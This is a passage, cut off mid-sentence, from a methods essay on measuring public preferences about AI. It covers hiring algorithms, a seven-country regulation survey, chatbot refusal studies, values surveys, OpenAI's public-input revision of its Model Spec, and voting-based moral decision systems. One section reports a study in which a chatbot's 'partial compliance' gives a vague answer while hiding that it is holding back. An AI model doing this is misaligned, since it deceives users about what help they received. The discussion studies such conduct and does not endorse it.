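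People affected by a decision don't always prefer that a human make it. In *Ruled by robots*, a laboratory experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022). Answers may also depend on whether researchers ask before or after the decision. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people (Choi and Chao, 2024). Those who received an unfavorable decision thought it fairer if it came from an AI than from a human, partly because they saw AI as unemotional. An applicant who asks for a human in a survey might therefore still find a rejection less fair when a human makes it.

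Evidence from real hiring is more relevant to using AI for part of the process than to letting it decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, describes a field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviewers, AI interviewers led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so these results are consistent with applicants wanting a human to decide. The review also reports two studies in which having a human manager check an AI's rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organization.

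### Why equal effects are not an exchange rate

Adding a human to the decision raised a system's chances of being chosen by 27.2 percentage points on average across the two versions, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised them by 28.5. Wang and colleagues warn that differences between effects are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another, so these results don't show that job seekers would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants to have a human decide.

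Suppose half of applicants care only about having a human and the other half only about errors. With two levels for each feature, both effects would be 25 percentage points. The first group would accept any number of errors to get a human and the second would accept no extra errors, so nobody would trade at the headline rate. The equal effects would correctly predict that applicants would split evenly between a human-run system with many errors and an AI-only system with few, but not what any applicant would give up.

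Of the 1,911 respondents who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose those with a human at a higher rate than those without. The strength of this preference varied between respondents with a standard deviation of 0.30, but a simulation in which everyone had the same preference produced 0.27 by chance. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore be noise, and real applicants are probably less divided than these figures suggest. The rate at which people trade accuracy for a human decision would still hold only for error rates like those in the survey, because the range of error rates shown affects how much weight people give each point.

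Researchers could measure how much people would really trade by having them give something up. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), participants performed tasks as workers and then chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. A similar experiment could offer workers an appeal in return for part of their pay.

The flat result shows that applicants want an appeal about as much when the system is more accurate, at least within the tested range. It doesn't show that accuracy can't make up for losing the appeal, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that better performance "does not substitute for a right applicants can invoke". If the effects are additive, an employer that removed the appeal could recover the lost 15.6 points by cutting wrongful rejections by about 11 percentage points, say from 30% to 19%. Whether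 regulators should allow this is a legal and moral question. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and they keep that right when the software becomes more accurate.

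## AI regulation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about its use in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

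The proposals varied on only three attributes. The quoted words are the ones respondents saw.

| Attribute | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | "people's safety against AI harms" | "technological innovation in AI" |
| Who would develop it | "government authorities" | "technology firms" |
| Where it would apply | "national level" | "international level" |

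Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens generally favor safety, government authority and international rules, and that the dominant approaches to regulation are systematically misaligned with what citizens want.

### What people chose

The table shows marginal means calculated from the published effects. Each innovation, firm or national figure is 100% minus the one shown. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

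| Respondents | Safety | Government | International | Safety's share of direct contests with innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 56.3% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 61.1% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 69% |
| Germany | 60.5% | 52.9% | 52.1% | 68% |
| United States | 58.4% | 51.4% | 50.2%* | 65% |
| South Africa | 57.1% | 48.5%* | 53.5% | 62% |
| Brazil | 54.7% | 48.7% | 52.3% | 58% |
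| India | 51.5%* | 50.8%* | 52.7% | 53% |
| China | 50.6%* | 55.2% | 48.0% | 51% |

Across all countries, respondents chose safety proposals 56.3% of the time and innovation proposals 43.7%, a gap of about 12 points. To find how often safety beat innovation directly, we have to remove the pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, which rules out 8 of the 64 possible pairs. In the remaining 56, the purposes match 24 times (43%) and differ 32 times. When they match, safety proposals win half the time. If $w$ is their share of the wins when the purposes differ, then

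$$\frac{24}{56}\times 50\%+\frac{32}{56}\times w=56.3\%,$$

so $w$ is about 61%. If the software had drawn every level independently, the same gap would have meant a share of between 62% and 63%. This is a share of contests, which is not the same as a majority of people.

The other two preferences are much weaker. Government proposals won about 52.5% of their direct contests with firms' proposals, and international proposals won about the same share against national ones. Respondents chose the proposal on the left 55.8% of the time, so position mattered more than twice as much as who would write the rules. This doesn't bias the estimates, because the computer placed the levels on each side equally often.

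The paper's main text reports a preference for safety in every country, but notes that the Chinese result was not significant (p = 0.072). According to the supplement, the Indian result was not significant either. The Chinese estimate is quite precise. Its 95% interval for the gap between safety and innovation runs from just below zero to 2.7 points, so Chinese respondents had, on average, at most a slight preference for safety. The Indian interval reaches 6.2 points, partly because only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education. The survey company corrected for this by giving some respondents up to 17 times the average weight. By the formula for unequal weights, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide only about as much precision as 300 equally weighted ones.

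The pooled figures also weight each country about equally, so Germany's results affect them about as much as India's. Weighting the countries by population would cut the safety gap from 12.5 points to about 5, because more than three quarters of the people in these seven countries live in China or India. The gap in favor of government would rise from about 3 points to about 5, so safety would no longer stand out as the public's main concern.

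### What "safety" meant

Respondents read a short introduction before each set of three comparisons. The workplace introduction mentioned AI replacing workers in call centers and warehouses, the policing one mentioned bias and privacy, and the warfare one mentioned arms races and human responsibility. "People's safety against AI harms" could therefore mean keeping a job in one comparison and limiting autonomous weapons in another. Yet the gap between safety and innovation was 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare.

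Respondents may have been applying a general principle to all three subjects. They may also have reacted to the wording, which describes protecting people from something already labeled a harm, while "Technological innovation in AI" doesn't mention anyone who would benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to avoid this problem by keeping the labels similar in length and tone and by describing both benefits and risks in the introductions. Researchers could check further by showing half the respondents an innovation level that specifies who would benefit, such as "people's access to better jobs and medicine through AI".

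Other surveys suggest that people think of different things when they hear about AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, a standard concerned with deaths. Someone who chose safety because she was worried about jobs may have no view on whether governments should test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The seven-country result is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular safety policy.

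The proposals also included no trade-off between safety and other goals. A Gallup survey of Americans did include one, and most people still chose safety. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 90% chose the rules, whereas safety won 65% of direct contests among Americans in the conjoint experiment. We would expect Gallup's figure to be higher, because its two options differed only in rules and speed. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which may appeal to people who would be wary of new ones.

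### People without an opinion

Respondents in the seven-country study could not answer "unsure" when they made their choices. A survey by the research organization RAND, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), shows why that matters. In March and April 2025, the survey asked 2,000 American adults how important it was to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10. It then asked whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" such systems, with seven options: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

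The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. That is plausible, since people with higher incomes, who may follow the subject more closely, were more likely to choose one of the partnerships. But some respondents may also have meant the answer literally. Someone who distrusts both the US government and the technology industry, and doesn't expect a partnership between them to be any better, would be expressing an opinion by choosing "none of the above".

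Respondents in the seven-country study had to choose even if they had no opinion. If those with no opinion choose at random, they pull every result toward 50%. If 40% of American respondents did this, safety's 65% win rate in direct contests would correspond to 75% among people with an opinion, and government's 52.5% to only 54%. We can't tell from the choices alone whether a country leans slightly one way or contains some people with strong views and many with none.

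Some evidence suggests that views about who should regulate AI were not well formed. The survey randomized the order of the three subjects, and the supplement reports how the effects changed with the order. Those figures imply that government authority had an advantage of only about half a point in the first set of comparisons, compared with 3 to 5 points in later sets. The preference for safety was about as strong at the start as at the end. Perhaps many people had never considered who should write the rules and worked out a view during the survey. Whatever the reason, AMCE estimates rely on the assumption that there is no such carryover, so researchers should probably report the first set separately.

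*Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* shows that letting respondents abstain when they dislike both options can change the sign of an AMCE as well as its size. For example, suppose 45 of 100 people want the government to write the rules, and the other 55 would choose technology firms over the government. But 20 of those 55 would prefer independent experts to either, and would abstain if they could. Firms win by 55 to 45 if everyone has to choose, but the government wins by 45 to 35 if people can abstain.

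Something like this could happen in the United States. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. Vigers and Lall also report that 54% wanted the government to create rules for AI companies and 53% wanted the companies to develop shared rules, so some people must have wanted both. The near tie between government and firms among Americans in the conjoint experiment may partly reflect people who would have liked to choose both.

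The ratings in the seven-country study could help separate these groups. Someone who gives both proposals a 4 ("neither support nor oppose") probably has no strong opinion, while someone who gives both a 1 dislikes them equally. The published averages combine these people with everyone else, but the researchers could count them from the existing data.

### Comparing countries and groups

The seven-country study avoids the reference-level problem in the earlier comparison of younger and older respondents because each of its attributes has only two levels. The problem would return if researchers added a third purpose for regulation, such as protecting jobs. Besides marginal means, Leeper and colleagues recommend an overall test of whether the groups differ on any attribute level. The result of this test does not depend on which level is the reference.

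But in a forced choice, even a marginal mean depends on the alternatives. With that third purpose, safety could have a lower figure in one country only because people there strongly favored protecting jobs. Similarly, China's 50.6% shows that safety and innovation were about equally popular there, possibly because people want both. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere, and they agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation (5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 in India). Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the high ratings to differences in how people use rating scales, which is likely but hard to prove.

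Some of the difference between elites and other respondents may be a difference between countries. The researchers defined elites as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. Among elites, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger than among people who had none of these. However, the researchers pooled all seven countries, and 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes by their own country's standards, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably included many people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. China also had the strongest preference for government. Comparing elites with others within each country would show how much of the difference is due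 to country.

The same could be true of the finding that people who consider AI risky favor safety more strongly, because Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI. That finding is unsurprising anyway, since people who expect harm from AI have reason to want protection from it.

### Are governments out of step with their citizens?

To compare these preferences with real policies, Lundgren and Tallberg predicted how often respondents would choose each of the eight possible packages. They matched the European Union's AI Act to the package with safety, government authority and international rules, and current American policy to the one with innovation, technology firms and national rules. They describe the Chinese approach as a mix of rapid innovation and state control, which is closest to the package with innovation, government authority and national rules. The table gives predictions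 for these three packages, calculated from the published regressions.

| Package and its supposed real-world model | All seven countries | German respondents | American respondents | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international (EU) | 59% | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| Innovation, government, national (China) | 44% | 40% | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation, firms, national (US) | 41% | 35% | 40% | 46% |

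This analysis, which was not preregistered, mostly presents the three effects in another form, because the model simply adds them up. Adding them seems reasonable, since the tests showed at most small interactions between the attributes. But each package appeared about 32,000 times, so the researchers could have reported how often people chose it without using a model.

The paper calls these percentages "predicted support", which is misleading. Each is a package's chance of being chosen over a typical rival, and the eight percentages must average 50% even if people love or hate every package. The ratings are a better guide to support. They imply an average of about 4.8 out of 7 for the package resembling the EU's approach and 4.5 for the one resembling America's, so the average respondent slightly supported both.

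The predictions also don't show that Chinese policy conflicts with what Chinese citizens want. Among Chinese respondents, the package closest to their government's approach ranked second of eight, about one point behind the same package with safety in place of innovation. It appears to conflict with public preferences only when compared with the seven-country average, which includes people the Chinese government doesn't represent, such as Brazilians and Germans. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize official policy in a survey, but if so, we can't use their answers to judge whether the policy is misaligned.

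The evidence is better for the United States. American respondents were 20 points more likely to choose the EU-style package than the American-style one, and about 17 of those points came from preferring safety to innovation. So whether American policy is out of step with the public depends almost entirely on whether it really puts innovation ahead of safety. If it does, other polls support the researchers' conclusion. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

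The seven-country study could not measure support for deregulation, because all eight packages were regulations of some kind. Its categories are also broad. Lundgren and Tallberg place the OECD's AI Principles, which are recommendations, in the same package as the EU's AI Act, which is a law with fines. A respondent who chose "international level" may have been thinking of either, or of a global treaty that doesn't exist. Germany was the only EU country in the sample, so the results can't show whether the AI Act suits people in the other 26.

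A more direct test of misalignment would show respondents summaries of the actual rules of the EU, the United States and China, including the penalties and likely costs, without saying which government wrote them. Citizens of each country could then compare their own government's rules with the others, or reject all of them.

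## Rules for chatbots: what attribute tables leave out

Companies write rules for AI too, and people who will never read a regulation run into them whenever a chatbot turns down a request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied such refusals with a design close to a conjoint experiment. They gave 480 Americans simulated exchanges with four chatbots, and each person rated eight answers. The requests looked harmless, such as asking for some classic jokes, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. The jokes might be for a coffee-table book, or for reworking into something offensive to a particular group. The chatbot then either complied fully or responded in one of four other ways:

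| Response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives its reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers safer, related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives a vague, general answer without saying that it is holding anything back |

Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they were imagining. Partial compliance came second of the five responses, and it lowered favorable ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in ratings, although people imagining a harmful motive reacted worse to a refusal.

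These results do not show that the public wants chatbots to help people with bad intentions. Participants answered as the person who wanted the jokes, and nobody asked the group the jokes might offend. Zheng and colleagues had also screened every answer for harmful content, so even full compliance with a malicious request produced nothing dangerous. They could not check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles.

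A conjoint experiment on the same question would have to describe partial compliance in words. "Answers in general terms" sounds tactful, while "gives a vague answer and hides that it is holding back" sounds dishonest, though both are accurate. Zheng and colleagues' participants read the vague answer itself, with no mention that it was a refusal. Like the people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot in the experiment described earlier, they judged an answer without knowing the rule behind it. Their ratings are good evidence of how users will feel during a conversation. A company that publishes its rules also needs to know what people think of this rule after reading it, and an attribute table is better suited to measuring that.

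Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. They see this as a mismatch with what users want, but someone who thinks a chatbot should be open about refusing might agree with that ranking.

### Words that everyone approves of

The wording problem is worse when a table names a value instead of describing conduct. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these instructions by the values they mentioned. They found that 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other value.

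Most of these people used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted it to say things that are unpopular or politically incorrect. These instructions would produce different answers to a question about vaccines. In one of the survey's test conversations, a participant dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

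Suppose a conjoint experiment uses "truthful" and "sometimes untruthful" as levels, and that being truthful makes everyone 30 points more likely to choose a chatbot. The AMCE is +30. Now suppose the researcher replaces the labels with conduct. One chatbot gives only the view most experts hold, and the other also gives the main dissenting views. If half the respondents are 30 points more likely to choose the experts-only chatbot and half are 30 points less likely, the AMCE is

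$$0.5\times 30+0.5\times(-30)=0.$$

A developer can't tell from the first result which of the two chatbots to build, even though it looks like a public mandate. The developer can at least learn from the second result that people disagree, provided the researcher looks at how individuals differ as well as at the average.

Even trained coders agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. A second coder independently read a tenth of the answers, and agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 49% figure for truth is approximate. The other 51% did not necessarily care less about truth, since the answers averaged only 40 words and people may not ask for what they take for granted.

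Open answers can reveal disagreements that a researcher might not have thought to include in a table. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether the AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. The 11% who mentioned safety restrictions were also divided, with 65% in favor and 23% against. But these shares describe only the people who raised each subject, so a researcher would still need a survey that asks everyone about it.

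In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked every respondent the same questions. In March 2024, 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans rated how important four criteria were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
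| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

All eight averages are above the midpoint, which is unsurprising because people rated each criterion separately. Americans gave higher ratings on the first three criteria, but the two countries hardly differed on the fourth. A general tendency among Americans to give higher ratings may therefore explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it.

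The criteria also overlap. Suppose women are 10% of chief executives but only 3% of those in the pictures used to train an image generator. If a user asks for 100 pictures of chief executives, an accurate service should show about 10 women. So should a service that corrects bias, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch define bias as a departure from the real distribution. An aspirational service might show 50. Accuracy and bias reduction require the same pictures here, yet Americans rated accuracy half a point higher than bias reduction. A conjoint experiment could use 3, 10 and 50 women as its levels, so that respondents who disagreed about which is best would be judging the same pictures.

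### The same value in different situations

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked people to choose between descriptions of AI conduct. They recruited 1,789 American adults and analyzed the choices of 1,649. The study covers five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity), which form ten pairs. For each pair, respondents read one scenario and chose which of two described responses was better AI behavior. Respondents later saw all ten scenarios again, with the two responses in reverse order.

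Support for the response that represented autonomy varied widely. The table counts only people who made the same choice both times.

| What the user wants | Chose the autonomy response | Value behind the other response |
|---|---|---|
| A satirical sketch that exaggerates male stereotypes | 74% | Equity |
| A long-range drone for heavy loads, said to be for disaster relief | 55% | Safety |
| A schedule for an alternative treatment in place of chemotherapy | 38% | Honesty |
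| A resignation letter after a bad day at work | 36% | Helpfulness |

An experiment with "respects the user's autonomy" as a level would average over whatever situations its respondents imagined. Mitic and colleagues' design avoids this, but we can't tell from it why the four results differ. Each pair of values had only one scenario, so people may have been reacting to the competing value or to some detail of the story. Using several scenarios for each pair would help separate these explanations.

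Researchers still have to decide which value each response represents. In the resignation scenario, the "helpfulness" response first asks the user about savings and job prospects, while the "autonomy" response just writes the letter. Another researcher might label the first response "safety" and the second "helpfulness". With those labels, the study would report different shares of people putting each value first, even if everyone made the same choices.

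This affects one of the paper's main results, which depends on the labels. Mitic and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models and report that 37% of participants put helpfulness or autonomy first, while none of the 23 models did. Comparing answers to a single scenario doesn't rely on the labels. In one scenario, 74% of people with consistent answers wanted the chatbot to write the satirical sketch as requested, but the models chose that response only 30% of the time.

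Of the 504 people who answered consistently in all ten scenarios, only 23% made choices that fit any single ranking of the five values, compared with the 12% we would expect from random choices. A developer who knew that a user chose honesty over autonomy in one scenario could not safely assume the user would do so in the next.

### What a reversed answer means

On average, participants made the same choice both times in 79.3% of scenarios. This is toward the upper end of the range in the eight conjoint experiments that Clayton and colleagues reran. Mitic and colleagues interpret the reversals as a sign that participants were nearly indifferent between the options. They note that participants spent an average of 9 seconds longer on scenarios where their two choices differed, which suggests they were not clicking carelessly.

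The extra time suggests effort more than indifference. Someone who doesn't care about either response could choose quickly, and someone who cares a great deal about both might hesitate and then change her mind. Some scenarios may also take longer to read and be harder to follow, which could cause both slow answers and reversals.

Even if the interpretation is right, dropping the reversals does not remove everyone without a preference. If such people choose at random each time, half of them will give the same answer twice by luck. A reversal rate of 20.7% then implies no preference in about 41% of cases. Half of those cases stay in the data, where they make up

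$$\frac{20.7}{79.3}\approx 26\%$$

of the answers that look like consistent preferences. For the satirical sketch, where 17.9% of people reversed their choice, the same calculation would raise support for writing it as requested from 74% to about 81% among people who had a preference.

After each choice, researchers could ask whether the other response would also have been acceptable and whether the decision was difficult. A developer can choose whichever rule is cheaper or safer if people are indifferent, but should expect complaints about either rule if they are torn.

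### Judging the machine or the people who program it

Mitic and colleagues asked which response was better AI behavior. A company has the slightly different task of deciding which behavior to build into a product that will face the same situation many times. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether this difference affects people's answers, though with a robot instead of a chatbot.

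In one study, 1,002 American adults each read one of four versions of a scenario in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. They then said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom respondents judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
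| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column could easily be chance. When the story mentioned engineers, fewer people approved of sacrificing the one miner, whether they were judging the robot or its programmers. Support was 13.4 points lower when people were asked what the engineers should program the robot to do than when they were asked what the robot should do, which is the clearest difference (p = 0.001). The engineers also got less support than the repairman, but those differences are borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). So there is stronger evidence that people judge programmers differently from robots than that they judge programmers differently from other people.

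Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. One is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. The other is that some people may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Either objection could apply to a chatbot. A person might forgive a chatbot that once kept quiet about a user's threat and still oppose a rule requiring it to always keep quiet.

A change of 13 points is as large as many of the effects in the AI studies. Most people favored diverting the train in every version, but a change that size could have reversed the majority on a more evenly divided question. If the results will inform a company's rules, the survey should ask what rule the company should adopt. A researcher who isn't sure how much the choice of question matters can randomly assign half the respondents to judge the chatbot and half to judge the company's rule.

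### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this public document combines background values with explicit rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices.

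OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This is only indirect evidence that they agreed with the Spec, because the model had to interpret vague passages and had already been trained on data about human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

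OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants had not seen.

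One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. According to the website OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase reports that OpenAI kept its restriction on tailored political content because of the risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale, and put off a decision on erotica.

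A rule like this is hard to derive from a ranking. Suppose participants rank a persuasive leaflet above a curt refusal to write one. They may want chatbots to write leaflets for a broad audience, or to write political content of any kind. They may also just dislike the curtness, which would fit what Zheng and colleagues found. A conjoint experiment has an advantage here because it could vary the audience, the topic and the manner of refusal independently.

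A disadvantage of attribute tables is that respondents would see a summary of each answer instead of the answer itself. Researchers could still draw attributes at random, but have a language model write a full answer for each combination. They would need to check that the answers didn't also differ in length or quality, because such differences would violate information equivalence.

Neither method replaces asking people about the final wording, and OpenAI did not ask them about it. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. For instance, people who approved of erotica for adults did not have to consider how a chatbot would keep it from children.

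### Rules with conditions

Many of the instructions in the PRISM survey were conditional. One person wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, but they don't give a percentage. The survey question had also invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so we don't know how many would have made this distinction unprompted.

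An attribute with only "sounds human" and "doesn't sound human" as levels would miss this. Suppose 50 of 100 people want a chatbot that sounds human and 50 want one that doesn't. With those two levels, the result is a tie. Now suppose the experiment adds a third level, "sounds human only if the user asks", which 40 people in each camp like best. The other 10 in each camp prefer their own camp's rule and put the conditional one second. The conditional rule would beat "always" by 90 to 10, and "never" by the same margin. The two-level experiment would show only a divided public, even though all 100 people prefer the conditional rule to the other camp's rule.

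Some survey questions already have this form. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models influence users' views, includes separate statements that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible "if the user is informed" and "even if the user is not informed". The same approach could turn vague values into levels for a conjoint experiment. The last two rows below adapt scenarios from Mitic and colleagues.

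| Value word | Conduct that a respondent can picture | A conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Gives only the view that most experts hold | Adds the main dissenting views if the user asks |
| Humanlike | Talks the way a friend would | Talks plainly unless the user asks for a friendlier style |
| Respects autonomy | Writes the resignation letter at once | Asks about savings first, then writes the letter if the user still wants it |
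| Safe | Declines to give a schedule for stopping an antidepressant | Gives the standard schedule if the user says that no doctor is available |

Adding conditional levels to a table requires more data. If an attribute has four equally common levels instead of two, each appears half as often, so the researcher needs about twice as many respondents to compare two levels with the same precision.

The situation a chatbot faces should not be an attribute in the table. If it were, a respondent might have to compare a chatbot helping a novelist with one answering a suicidal teenager, and the researcher would learn little about either rule from her choice. The researcher can instead describe one situation above the table that both chatbots face, and vary it at random between tasks. The researcher can then test whether people want the same rule in each situation.

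A condition must also be something the chatbot can detect. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the person with the coffee-table book and the person with the grudge typed the same request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for those jokes and 10 of them mean harm. "Helps unless the user means harm" would probably be the most popular level in any survey, but no chatbot could follow it from the request alone. It could help all 1,000, refuse all 1,000, or ask what the jokes are for and accept that some of the 10 will lie. Before changing the Spec, OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. Respondents should choose among rules a chatbot can carry out, and researchers should tell them roughly how many people each rule would help, inconvenience or fail to stop.

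## Using average effects as targets for machines

In OpenAI's exercise, staff read the public's rankings and then decided for themselves which rules to change. Other researchers have used people's choices more directly, to build a program that settles new moral dilemmas, to score language models by how closely they match the human average, and to train chatbots. All of these uses need a formula for combining the choices of people who disagree.

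### A car that consults 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the Moral Machine to build a system that decides whom a self-driving car should spare. They had 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. The system works in four steps:

1. Describe each possible outcome of a crash with 23 numbers, or features. Twenty of them count the victims of each type, such as girls, doctors or dogs. The others give the total number of victims and record whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally.
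2. Find a set of weights for each voter, one per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives that voter's score for an outcome.
3. Average the weights over all voters.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

For the second step, let $\beta_i$ be the weights of voter $i$, and let $x$ and $z$ be the features of two outcomes. The model assumes that

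$$P(\text{voter } i \text{ chooses } x \text{ over } z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when the two outcomes have the same score, and it approaches 100% as the chosen outcome's lead grows. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

Averaging weights can have the same odd effect as averaging choices. The weights below give the same chatbot rankings that Ana, Ben and Chloe had earlier.

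| | Asks first | Says when unsure | Keeps conversations private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Ben | −1 | +2 | +4 |
| Chloe | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Average | +0.67 | +2 | +0.33 |

If two chatbots differ only in whether they ask first, the averaged weights give a higher score to the one that asks, even though Ben and Chloe both prefer the one that doesn't.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with the averaged model in place, plurality, Borda count and several other common voting rules all select the outcome with the highest average score. This doesn't settle which rule to use when people disagree, because the averaging has already removed Ana's disagreement with the other two. The model represents society as one person who has the averaged weights and whose answers vary by chance.

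Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their system's decisions in 3,000 test dilemmas with a Borda count over the individual voters' models. With two possible outcomes, where a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time. With ten outcomes, they agreed 95.1% of the time.

However, this test doesn't check whether the individual models are accurate. The average voter judged only 14 dilemmas, and many sets of 23 weights would fit 14 answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the right winner from five outcomes only about 75% of the time. The method also gives some voters more influence than others. It assumes the same amount of random error for everyone, so voters who answer consistently get larger weights than those who waver, and larger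 weights have more effect on the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They would use it only after every technical way of avoiding a crash had failed and the law had left the choice open. They also ask whether the model should include features such as gender and profession.

### What happens to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model divides a population into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. We can picture the two groups' weights as arrows of equal length. The groups agree about every dilemma if the arrows point the same way, disagree about half of all dilemmas if the arrows are at right angles, and disagree about all of them if the arrows point in opposite directions.

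The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. If the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$ and the angle between the groups' arrows is $\varphi$, the averaged arrow is at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

The minority then wins a share $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed dilemmas. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

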